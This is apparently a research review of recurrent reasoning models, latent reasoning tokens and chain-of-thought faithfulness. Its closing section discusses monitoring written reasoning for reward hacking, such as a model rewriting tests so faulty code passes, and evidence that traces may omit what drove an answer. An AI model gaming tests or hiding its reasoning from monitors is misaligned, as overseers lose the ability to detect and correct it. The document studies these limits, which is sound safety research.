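Using separate networks, as HRM does, lowered accuracy even though it doubled the number of parameters. But keeping two states and making more updates within each pass both helped. Jolicoeur-Martineau had cited ARC Prize's tests as evidence that these inner updates hardly mattered. Her own results suggest they can matter a good deal on Sudoku if training backpropagates through them. TRM lost nearly all of its advantage when it used HRM's gradient shortcut instead.

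These figures support a division between an answer and working space, a weaker claim than a division between a slow planner and a fast worker. They do not show why repeated updates work better than a larger, deeper network. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspected that a small network used many times overfits less, but had no theory to support this.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a copy of TRM that ARC Prize had released. The model solved 40.00 per cent of the puzzles when given the correct puzzle labels and none when given blank or random ones. This is unsurprising, because the label is the model's only information about which rule to apply. A person given the test grid with the wrong puzzle's examples would also fail.

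They suggested that each label retrieves a stored program for its puzzle, but said they had not looked inside the model to check. They also wrote that the evaluation labels do not occur in training. This conflicts with ARC Prize's account of the method and is hard to reconcile with their own result, since the model could not use an untrained label to identify the right rule.

The released model reached 38.25 per cent after its first recursion and 40.50 per cent after its fourth, and running it for longer did not help. This fits ARC Prize's finding that repetition matters more in training than in use. However, the test may reveal little about the outer loop, because these recursions may be inner updates to z. The released model has four recursions where the original TRM has six, and six is the number of inner updates to z in the original.

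Voting over 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle had a bigger effect, adding nearly 11 points to the 29.25 per cent success rate of a single attempt at the unaltered puzzle. ARC Prize had found voting less important in HRM, but it had mostly compared larger pools of votes with smaller ones.

### Do the modules have the roles their names suggest?

Two other groups removed the hierarchy from HRM. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) deleted the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers, keeping the total number of layers the same. This version did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The slow module's extra computation therefore brought no visible benefit in that test.

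A year later, Rodrigues and Kang (2026, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*) compared HRM with transformers of about the same size on 500 hard Sudokus. A transformer that made one pass solved at most 0.4 per cent. One that repeated its layers 16 times, with a single state and no hierarchy, solved 51.4 per cent, slightly more than HRM. That small lead means little, because 51.4 per cent was the best score among several saved versions tested on the same puzzles, and another version solved only 25.4 per cent. The gap between one pass and 16 is far too large to come from picking the best version.

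Rodrigues and Kang also tested what each module does in a trained HRM. Partway through a puzzle, they replaced one module's state with its state from a different puzzle. The table shows how much this changed the percentage of correct cells for Sudoku and of valid paths for mazes.

| State replaced | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow module | −60.6 points | −0.8 points |
| Fast module | −2.3 points | −43.2 points |

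The slow module holds the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast module holds the developing path in mazes. The slow module still matters in mazes at the last step, when HRM reads the answer from it. We would not expect this reversal if the modules had fixed roles as planner and worker. The model apparently learns to use the two states in whatever way suits the task.

The hierarchy seems unnecessary for Sudoku, but the evidence does not rule out a small contribution on ARC-AGI-1. Both conclusions concern models with about 27 million parameters and little training data. Wang and colleagues also reported near-perfect Sudoku accuracy after training on 3.8 million puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang started from 1,000 puzzles and did not test whether a flat model could match that accuracy. Sapient has since released a language model under the same name, *HRM-Text-1B*, tagged "hierarchical-reasoning".

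### Refinement or guessing

With the hierarchy largely discounted, the refinement loop became the main explanation for HRM's performance. ARC Prize presented refinement loops as a central theme of its 2025 results. But it was still unclear whether each pass refines the answer. Ren and Liu examined HRM's passes one at a time, mainly on Sudoku, in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (January 2026).

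Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from pass to pass. On individual puzzles, it usually dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many passes, and then either fell abruptly to zero or never reached it. During this plateau, HRM's state often stayed near a false fixed point, a stable state that corresponds to a wrong answer. When Ren and Liu started HRM closer to the correct fixed point, it reached the solution in one or two passes. When they started it closer to the false one, it stayed there for many passes or permanently.

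The researchers concluded that HRM guesses, and that more guesses should therefore improve its accuracy. They gave it nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and took a vote among its answers, which raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Accuracy rose to 96.9 per cent when they also added votes from ten versions of the model saved during training and mixed easier puzzles into the training data.

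HRM also failed on some puzzles with only one empty cell, and on very easy puzzles it often found the correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one. Those changes contradict the assumption behind HRM's gradient shortcut, that the model's state stops changing once it finds the solution. But HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, and the failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added easier ones to the training data. The failures are therefore better evidence of a gap in the training data than of guessing.

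The gain from voting is not strong evidence of guessing either, because any solver that makes inconsistent mistakes benefits from several attempts. Careful deduction can also produce a sudden solution in Sudoku, where one digit may settle many others. The false fixed points are the best evidence of guessing, because they suggest that the model's search moves to a nearby stable state and has no reliable way to leave it if the answer is wrong.

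Rodrigues and Kang described the same model as performing "iterative refinement". They found that accuracy rose steadily over 16 passes, and that moving a later state of the slow module to an earlier pass improved the result slightly. Both findings are averages over hundreds of puzzles, and sudden jumps at different times on different puzzles would produce the same smooth curve. Their plots of individual states agree with Ren and Liu's in showing that solved puzzles converged to a stable state, while many unsolved ones kept oscillating.

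On mazes, HRM had a valid path in 24.7 per cent of cases after one pass and 88.7 per cent after two, then levelled off near 93 per cent, so the loop mostly makes one large correction there. The claim that the loop improves performance has survived every test so far, but its proposed mechanism, gradual refinement, has held up only in part. How the loop helps depends on the puzzle.

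## Latent reasoning tokens

HRM works out its answers in internal states and outputs nothing until the end. A language model usually solves a hard problem by writing out a chain of thought before its answer, which takes many tokens and forces every step into words. Researchers have tried to make language models work more like HRM by training them to replace part or all of this text with latent reasoning tokens ("latent tokens"), which are internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself. Hao and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Coconut, in 2024, and Shen and colleagues followed with CODI in 2025.

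Latent reasoning tokens are vectors that people cannot read directly, so claims about what they do rest on indirect evidence. In later tests, models answered just as well without their latent tokens on some tasks but lost most of their accuracy on others.

### How a model feeds a vector back

When a model writes text, its last layer produces a vector at the current position. The model converts this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and takes that token's embedding (the vector that stands for it) as the next input. A latent step skips the choice of a token and feeds back the vector itself. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the process as

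h_t = F(x, e₁, …, e_t)

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, F gives the transformer's output at the last position, and e₁, …, e_t are the latent tokens so far. The function g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a trained transformation. At t = 0 the model has only the question. After K latent steps it returns to text, and the probability of an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, … is

p(y | x, e₁, …, e_K) = Πₘ p(yₘ | x, e₁, …, e_K, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

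Coconut trains a model in stages. The model first learns from complete written solutions, and each later stage replaces more of the written steps with latent tokens. The loss covers only the remaining text. CODI trains in a single stage, in which a teacher reasons in writing and a student that uses latent tokens learns to match the teacher's internal state at the end of the reasoning.

Hao and colleagues argued that a latent token can hold several possible next steps at once, because the model doesn't have to choose a single word. They probed Coconut on graph problems and concluded that it works somewhat like breadth-first search, which explores every route one step from the start, then every route two steps away, and so on. They also concluded that the model gradually concentrates on the routes that reach the goal. Researchers who studied CODI could decode the results of intermediate calculations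 from its latent tokens, so they described the tokens as a scratchpad.

### The same patterns without recurrence

To test both claims, Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small with six latent tokens separately on two tasks, ProsQA and GSM8K. ProsQA consists of graph problems written in words. In a typical problem, the model is told that Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a terpus and every terpus is a gerpus, along with some irrelevant facts, and must answer whether Eva is a gerpus or a boompus. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

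Their main control replaced the latent tokens with pause tokens, trained vectors that are the same for every question. This model followed Coconut's training stages and had extra positions to compute in, but never fed its output back as input. A second control kept this feedback but drew examples from other training stages 30 per cent of the time. They also forced latent positions into two models without latent training, the original GPT-2 and one trained on written reasoning.

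To test whether the models searched the graph, the researchers interrupted each one after k latent tokens, started a sentence with "Every", and measured the probability it gave to each candidate at depth k. Coconut showed the published pattern, in which the correct candidates became more likely and the probability became less spread out as k grew, but so did the pause-token model. With the altered curriculum, the pattern reversed even though the recurrence was intact. The training stages therefore explain the pattern better than the recurrence does. The probability also fell mostly on correct candidates, whereas a model holding several routes at once should have given substantial probability to wrong ones as well.

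To test the claim that latent tokens act as a scratchpad, researchers passed each one through the model's output layer and checked whether the decoded token matched an intermediate result in the written solution. The pause-token model produced more matches overall than CODI. CODI's decoded tokens alternated between results and formatting symbols. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as alternating storage and calculation, but a similar pattern appeared in the model trained only on written reasoning. If the scratchpad were ordered, the third latent token should match the third step, but this agreement fell sharply at later steps in every model.

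Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiments with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The pause-token model again matched Coconut's search pattern. The altered curriculum, which had reversed that pattern in the smaller model, now made it peak partway through. CODI's alternation disappeared.

These controls show that the decoded pattern is not evidence for the recurrence, Coconut's new component. They do not prove that Coconut never searches, because a pause-token model can also compute across its layers and extra positions, and might do some search itself.

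Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested the search claim differently and found that latent steps leave more options open than written ones. They ran Coconut's first few steps on a GSM8K problem in latent form, then sampled the rest of the solution in words 100 times. After one latent step, the samples contained 18.8 different next steps on average, compared with 3.7 after one written step. After five steps, the figures were 15.8 and 1.3.

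Hao and colleagues' account of breadth-first search already includes a narrowing towards the goal, so the eventual fall in the number of options is weak evidence against it, although Cui and colleagues argued that such a search would keep adding possibilities. The accuracy figures are more informative. After five latent steps, at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 69.1 per cent of problems, compared with 44.1 per cent after five written steps. But the most common answer was correct less often, at 39.4 per cent compared with 43.6 per cent. Variety alone does not show that the model was comparing routes, because a vector that no longer encoded the right next step would also produce varied continuations.

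### Removing the latent tokens

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent or pause tokens from the trained models, so each model went straight from the question to its output. The table gives the accuracy of the GPT-2 versions.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, tokens removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
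| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored 19 points higher than written reasoning and kept the whole advantage without its latent tokens. The pause-token model scored almost the same. Coconut's training helped on this task, but any search the latent tokens might perform in the finished model cannot explain the gain.

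On GSM8K, removing the latent tokens lowered Coconut's accuracy by 28 points and CODI's by 16. Part of such a drop can come from the unfamiliar format. Pause tokens are identical for every question, yet removing them from the Llama version lowered accuracy from 26.8 to 3.9 per cent, slightly more than Coconut's drop from 33.2 to 12.1. Comparing trained models gives better evidence that recurrence helps. Coconut scored 9.3 points higher than the pause-token model with GPT-2 and 6.4 points higher with Llama, with non-overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. Written reasoning still scored higher than Coconut on GSM8K with both models.

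The altered-curriculum model scored higher on GSM8K without its latent tokens, possibly because of its mixed training. Cui and colleagues found that a similar training mixture led Coconut to write out the remaining steps when it received fewer latent tokens. If the altered-curriculum model did the same, removing the tokens only moved its reasoning back into words. Its score of 39.1 per cent is close to the 41.9 per cent for written reasoning.

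Removal alone cannot rule out self-repair. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on a different question and restored selected internal values from the original run. They measured the recovery as

recovery = 1 − D_restored / D_different

where D is the average KL divergence between the original output probabilities and those of the altered run. A value of 1 means that the original output came back completely. On ProsQA, restoring the latent tokens recovered nothing, while restoring the question recovered most of the output. On GSM8K, restoring all the latent tokens together produced the strongest recovery in the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. Those tokens must have carried information specific to the question, which the removal test could not establish. In Llama, the effect remained strong for CODI but was negligible for Coconut.

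The latent tokens on ProsQA also barely changed from one step to the next. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, none of the rules that Aswal and colleagues fitted predicted the next vector much better than copying the previous one, although a small part of the vector kept changing. If the model were searching one level deeper at every step, the vectors should have changed more.

They concluded that models use latent tokens to varying degrees, and that classifying the tokens as either "used" or "bypassed" is too simple. Their evidence is that, on ProsQA, amplifying the directions to which the loss was most sensitive flipped more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. But this required scaling those directions by factors of up to 100, far beyond their normal size. The result shows that latent tokens can affect an answer under extreme conditions, but it shows little about whether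 they normally do.

### Swapped tokens and added noise

Swapping latent tokens between questions keeps the inputs realistic, because the model still receives tokens it produced itself. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They swapped either the latent tokens or the written reasoning between questions. The last column gives the share of answers that changed when they swapped the latent tokens.

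| Model | Written reasoning, before → after | Latent tokens, before → after | Answers changed, latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping the latent tokens changed up to 23 per cent of answers, so the tokens evidently had some influence. But the changes hurt about as often as they helped, so the tokens' question-specific content contributed little or nothing to accuracy.

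Two features of the experiment limit this result. The models had learned to use latent tokens on logic puzzles, while MMLU largely tests knowledge, so they may never have learned to put anything useful in the tokens for such questions. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because text copied from another question probably supports that question's answer and so can mislead a model as well as remove its own reasoning.

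Cui and colleagues compared latent and written reasoning by adding noise just before the model gave its answer. They included two methods with stronger supervision, which ties the latent tokens closely to written steps during training. SIM-CoT adds a loss to CODI that trains each latent token to contain enough information to reconstruct a written step. CoLaR trains latent tokens to match averages over groups of written tokens. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

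| Method | Supervision | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | weak | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | weak | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | strong | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | – | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

The noise vectors were more than 100 times as long as a typical latent vector. Coconut and CODI kept their full accuracy on ProsQA under this noise, which is convincing evidence that they don't rely on the information it destroyed. The collapses in accuracy are harder to interpret. ProsQA questions offer two options, so a model that had lost only its reasoning would still be right about half the time. Written reasoning scored 0.4 per cent, which suggests that the noise stopped the model from producing a usable answer. The table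 therefore exaggerates how much more the model depends on written reasoning than on latent reasoning.

Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, replaced a growing fraction of each Coconut latent token with noise and gave the model five attempts at every GSM8K problem. The model solved 39.2 per cent of the problems at least once with no noise, 38.7 per cent with one fifth noise, 20.3 per cent with three fifths and 12.6 per cent with only noise. Coconut tolerated a little noise but lost about two thirds of its successes when noise replaced the tokens entirely, in line with the removal results for arithmetic.

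### Latent tokens for images

Researchers have also added latent tokens to models that answer questions about pictures. The tokens are meant to work like mental images. During training, the model receives a helper image, often an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the picture, and learns to produce latent tokens that match an encoding of the helper image.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues tested four such models in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026): LVR, Monet, ILVR and their own LanteRn. They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, random noise, or the encoding of a crop from an unrelated image, and in a fourth test they skipped the tokens altogether. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the unrelated crops changed accuracy by between −4 and +2 points. For every model on both main benchmarks, at least one replacement kept accuracy within 2 points of normal.

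The ablation also replaced latent tokens with unrelated crops because these, unlike zeros and noise, resemble the model's normal inputs. An input unlike anything in training can lower a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use the tokens' content. Zeros cut the accuracy of one version of Monet from 76 to 41 per cent on VisCoT, a set of image questions, but the same version scored 75 per cent with unrelated crops and 78 per cent with no latent tokens. Testing only zeros would have wrongly suggested that Monet relied on its latent tokens. Unrelated crops are also a stricter test of whether a model ignores the tokens, because plausible but wrong content should mislead a model that relies on them.

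*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion by replacing latent tokens with noise of the same mean and standard deviation. Mirage, a model trained for visual planning, scored 77.0 per cent normally, 76.2 per cent with this noise and 77.2 per cent when every latent token was the same fixed vector. Replacing the tokens with values close to zero reduced the score to 35.5 per cent, because the model began repeating itself. Monet's accuracy changed by at most 1 point on three benchmarks when all its latent tokens were identical.

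Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found the same pattern in a chess model. The model made legal moves in 48 of 100 positions whether it used its own latent tokens, a fixed vector or matched noise, but in only 1 position with exact zeros. After reinforcement learning, it made legal moves in 58 positions with either its own tokens or the fixed vector, and in 60 with noise. Kshirsagar suggested that latent reasoning mainly improves the model's parameters during training. That would also fit Coconut's results on ProsQA, and it resembles the finding that HRM's repeated passes help more during training than at inference.

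### Training with dummy tokens

Viveiros and colleagues tested whether the visual models ignored their latent tokens only because they produced poor ones. When the models were given the correct tokens, computed from the real helper images, accuracy on VisCoT rose by at most 4 points and usually by about 1.

They then trained a version of LanteRn with pause tokens, which had the same number of extra positions but was trained without the helper images. It reached 79 per cent accuracy, the same as LanteRn with the correct latent tokens, so the helper images had not made the task easier. These images were crops of a picture already in the model's input, so training did little to make the model use them.

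When Viveiros and colleagues hid the relevant part of the picture, so that only the latent tokens contained it, the model did learn to use them. It scored 75 per cent with the correct tokens, 61 per cent with unrelated crops and 59 per cent when trained with pause tokens. They also built a less artificial task, in which the model had to rotate a Tetris-like shape and choose the result from four options. It scored 86 per cent with latent tokens that encoded the rotation, but only 25 to 30 per cent with replacements, which is close to chance.

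But the model could not produce such tokens itself. On the rotation task, it scored 33 per cent with its own latent tokens, about the same as the pause-token version's 34 per cent. The tokens it generated were almost identical from one question to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). Visual latent tokens can work as claimed when they contain the right information, but in these models they either duplicated the picture or contained too little information.

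### When latent tokens do matter

Several studies found latent tokens that strongly affected the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing the early latent tokens changed many answers, and keeping more of them changed fewer. Small edits to an early token that left its length unchanged also steered the result. Transplanting a whole sequence of latent tokens from one problem into another tended to move the answer towards that of the original problem. This is the opposite of what happened in the MMLU swap.

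Other work on CODI found intermediate results in its latent tokens and used interventions to support the finding. According to *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), CODI computes and keeps the intermediate states of three- and four-step problems, although the last step reaches the answer by a more direct route. On problems with seven or nine steps, only the late intermediate states appear, so the scratchpad description fits short problems better than long ones. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on Coconut and CODI one step at a time. According to Aswal and colleagues' summary, the steps' influence was uneven and did not simply pass from each step to the next.

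Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, asked how well latent tokens can stand in for written reasoning. They compared the model's predictions for the last part of its output after written reasoning, after latent tokens T, and after neither:

R(T) = 1 − KL(T) / KL(nothing)

KL(T) is the divergence from the predictions that follow the written reasoning, so R is 1 if the latent tokens replace that reasoning perfectly and 0 if they do no better than leaving it out. On GSM8K, the latent tokens of CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the written reasoning's effect by this measure. They also did better than random vectors and latent tokens from other questions, so the effect depended on the tokens' content. These results are good evidence that the tokens carry useful information. They do not show that the model worked through the steps in order, because a vector containing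 only the finished answer could also score well.

The task explains much of the disagreement. On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI could answer from the question alone. Cui and colleagues call this a shortcut and blame the repetitive structure of the puzzles. "Shortcut" may be the wrong word, because a transformer can follow several links within its layers while it reads the question. Either way, the latent tokens are not needed. Arithmetic problems with several steps are harder to finish in one pass, and there the same methods lose much of their accuracy without latent tokens. The visual experiments support the same explanation under tighter control, since LanteRn began to use its latent tokens when researchers removed the information from the picture.

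Supervision also affects how much a model depends on its latent tokens, but less consistently. SIM-CoT is CODI with an extra loss, so comparing them mostly isolates that loss's effect. In Llama on GSM8K, noise cut SIM-CoT's accuracy by 46 points and CODI's by 28, which suggests that the extra loss increased this dependence. In GPT-2, both lost about 35 points. On ProsQA, SIM-CoT kept nearly all its accuracy, so a model that can answer without latent tokens may continue to do so even with stronger supervision.

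Making a model depend on its latent tokens also does not guarantee that they contain the reasoning. In Cui and colleagues' tests, CoLaR relied on its latent tokens most heavily. Without them, its accuracy was near zero on GSM8K and near chance on ProsQA. Yet the tokens failed Seddik and Fard's test of whether they could replace written reasoning, and even with them, CoLaR's accuracy on GSM8K was less than half of CODI's.

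## Written chains of thought

People can read a written chain of thought, unlike latent tokens, so developers use it to check whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful. These checks rely on assumptions beyond the claim that writing out reasoning helps the model, and experiments only partly support those assumptions.

### Three claims about the text

Suppose a model receives a maths problem and a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes ten steps of algebra and answers B. Someone might make three separate claims about those steps.

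The performance claim is that the model answers more questions correctly when it writes out its reasoning. The dependence claim is that the answer depends on the content of the steps, so different algebra would have led to a different answer. The completeness claim is that the text mentions everything that influenced the answer, including the professor's note if it had any effect.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other two, though people often treat it as if it did. Writing out steps could raise accuracy by giving the model more computation, whatever the steps contain. A model could also depend on its written algebra and still not mention that the note led it to settle a doubtful step in favour of B.

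Safety monitoring does not require the performance claim or a complete account of harmless influences. If the text contains a plan to rewrite a test so that faulty code passes, an overseer can investigate, whether or not writing it down affected what the model did. But anyone who treats an innocent-looking text as evidence of innocent behaviour must assume that any misconduct would have appeared in the text, which is a restricted completeness claim. The dependence claim can support this assumption indirectly, because if a model cannot carry out a harmful plan without writing down its steps, the plan has to appear in the text in some form.

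OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that chains of thought can be very useful for detecting reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. A second language model read o3-mini's chain of thought during programming tasks and looked for signs of reward hacking. This could be far more effective than checking only o3-mini's actions and outputs, even when the second model was GPT-4o, a weaker model. Models evidently write down a good deal of their misconduct, but this result doesn't show how much they omit.

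### Editing the text

Most tests of the dependence claim change a finished chain of thought and check whether the answer changes too. Researchers have used four main kinds of edit:

- They cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer at once. If the answer is already final after two of ten steps, the other eight did not determine it.
- They insert an error, such as a wrong number. If the answer stays the same, the model either ignored that step or corrected the mistake.
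- They paraphrase the steps. If accuracy falls, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.
- They replace the steps with filler, such as a row of dots. If accuracy holds, the extra computation was enough.

Lanham and colleagues ran all four tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. The gain in accuracy from writing out the reasoning didn't seem to come from extra computation alone or from particular phrasing. On most tasks, larger models relied on their written reasoning less than smaller ones did.

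Later work on filler has been more mixed. Wang (2026) reviews the evidence in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* and notes that meaningless strings preserve much of the gain on some tasks. The pause tokens that matched Coconut on ProsQA are a similar case. Whether the content of the steps matters therefore depends on the task, and one benchmark cannot show whether it matters for every task.

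### How much single steps matter

More recent studies measure the effect of each step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step s to make a corrupted version s′. They then asked the model for its answer immediately after that step and measured the probability of y*, the answer it gave after its full chain of thought. They did this both with the earlier steps intact (C) and with the numbers in those steps corrupted too (C′):

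score(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

The first difference measures whether the answer needs the step when the earlier steps are sound, and the second measures whether the step can lead to the answer when they are unreliable. Including both helps when two parts can do the same job.

Zhao and colleagues called a step "decorative" if its score was at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

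These shares are probably too high. A model asked to answer right after an early step in a long solution may be unlikely to give y*, whichever version of the step it has read, so even an essential step would score near zero. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which is what this problem would produce.

Their other experiments are better evidence that much of the text is dispensable. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved the accuracy of Nemotron3-Super-120B, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 chains of thought shortened in this way. On MATH its average reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. (That is a cut of one third, although the paper describes it as 66 per cent.)

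Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided editing the text. They stopped a model at each step, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

A(step) = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

A step counted as consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95 per cent confidence. In Qwen3-1.7B, with its longer "thinking" mode switched off, only 1.8 per cent of steps qualified. Two steps in one geometry solution looked like routine checks for a mistake. One made no difference, but the other raised that probability from about 52 to 94 per cent by uncovering a sign error.

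Nearly every response to AIME problems had at least one consequential step, while responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH-500 problems had one less often. This fits the idea that written reasoning matters more on hard tasks, but the difference is partly due to how consequential steps are measured. When a model is almost certain to reach the same answer from the start, no step can raise that answer's probability by much.

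A step can also score zero even though the model needs it. Suppose a model adds three numbers and always writes the correct subtotal first. Writing the subtotal doesn't change the probability of the right answer, because the model was going to write it anyway, but without it the model might fail. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they describe many problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". They base this on the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step, which rose from 24 to 61 per cent when they switched thinking mode on. But in every one of those continuations, the model still wrote out its reasoning before answering. The increase shows that the reasoning became more reliable, but it is weak evidence about whether the model needed it.

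Du and colleagues' experiment with hints is more informative. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Adding a hint that favoured the writer raised the share of responses siding with the writer from 37 to 95 per cent and reduced the share with any consequential reasoning step from 58 to 15 per cent. In most cases the hint had apparently determined the answer before the reasoning started.

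A model may need its chain of thought even when each single step has little effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or deleting one step rarely mattered, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the other steps. This resembles self-repair, except that the redundant information is in the text.

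Readers also have trouble telling which steps matter. Du and colleagues trained language models to predict the consequential steps from the text. The predictions reached about half the maximum score that measurement noise allowed on responses with wrong answers, and 10 to 20 per cent of it on correct responses. A monitor may therefore understand every sentence without knowing which ones produced the answer.

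### Training on traces from the wrong maze

All these studies examined models that had already learned to reason in words. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning has to be relevant during training. The researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training data contained a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists each cell A* considers, with its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check every line of the trace, which is impossible for reasoning in ordinary language.

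They then made a second training set by swapping the search traces between mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but had the trace of an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type that the models solved after training on 500,000 examples. The first three types have no loops, while the last two look more like caves.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
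|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did about as well as the others or better. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the Searchformer training from another random starting point, the model trained on swapped traces again did best on all five maze types. Traces clearly helped, since the Wilson model trained without them solved only 10 per cent of Wilson mazes. But the explanation that traces help by teaching a search procedure is wrong for these models.

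Further training with GRPO, which rewarded only correct paths, widened the gap between correct answers and valid traces. The accuracy of the Searchformer model with correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent on its own type of maze, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

Like any retrained ablation, this does not settle whether a model trained on correct traces uses them. On Wilson mazes, 97.7 per cent of that model's correct answers followed a valid trace, as one would expect if it used them. Relying on the trace may even explain why it did worse than the model trained on swapped traces. Across the five test sets, 36 per cent of its traces contained formatting errors, compared with 10 per cent for the swapped-trace model. A trace that must fit the maze is harder to write, and errors in the trace will lower the accuracy of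 a model that relies on it.

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy on Wilson mazes was 64.7 per cent with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8 with half and 60.0 with three quarters, but with all of them swapped it recovered to at least the level reached with correct traces. They concluded that consistency matters more than correctness. Alternatively, a model that sometimes receives useful traces may learn to rely on them, and the irrelevant ones then lead it to wrong answers.

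The last experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues used an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, with the traces written as English sentences. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze, by the most on depth-first mazes (99.3 against 76.6 per cent), and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five. These results are contrary to the rest, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. The model may have seen similar mazes in its original training, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, but there is no sign that irrelevant reasoning helped it.

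Valmeekam and colleagues argue against relying on written reasoning for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that it corresponds to internal computation. Their maze models show that a trace can look careful but have no connection to the answer. The maze models are weaker evidence that this happens in ordinary language models, which are trained on text in which the reasoning usually fits the problem.

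### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

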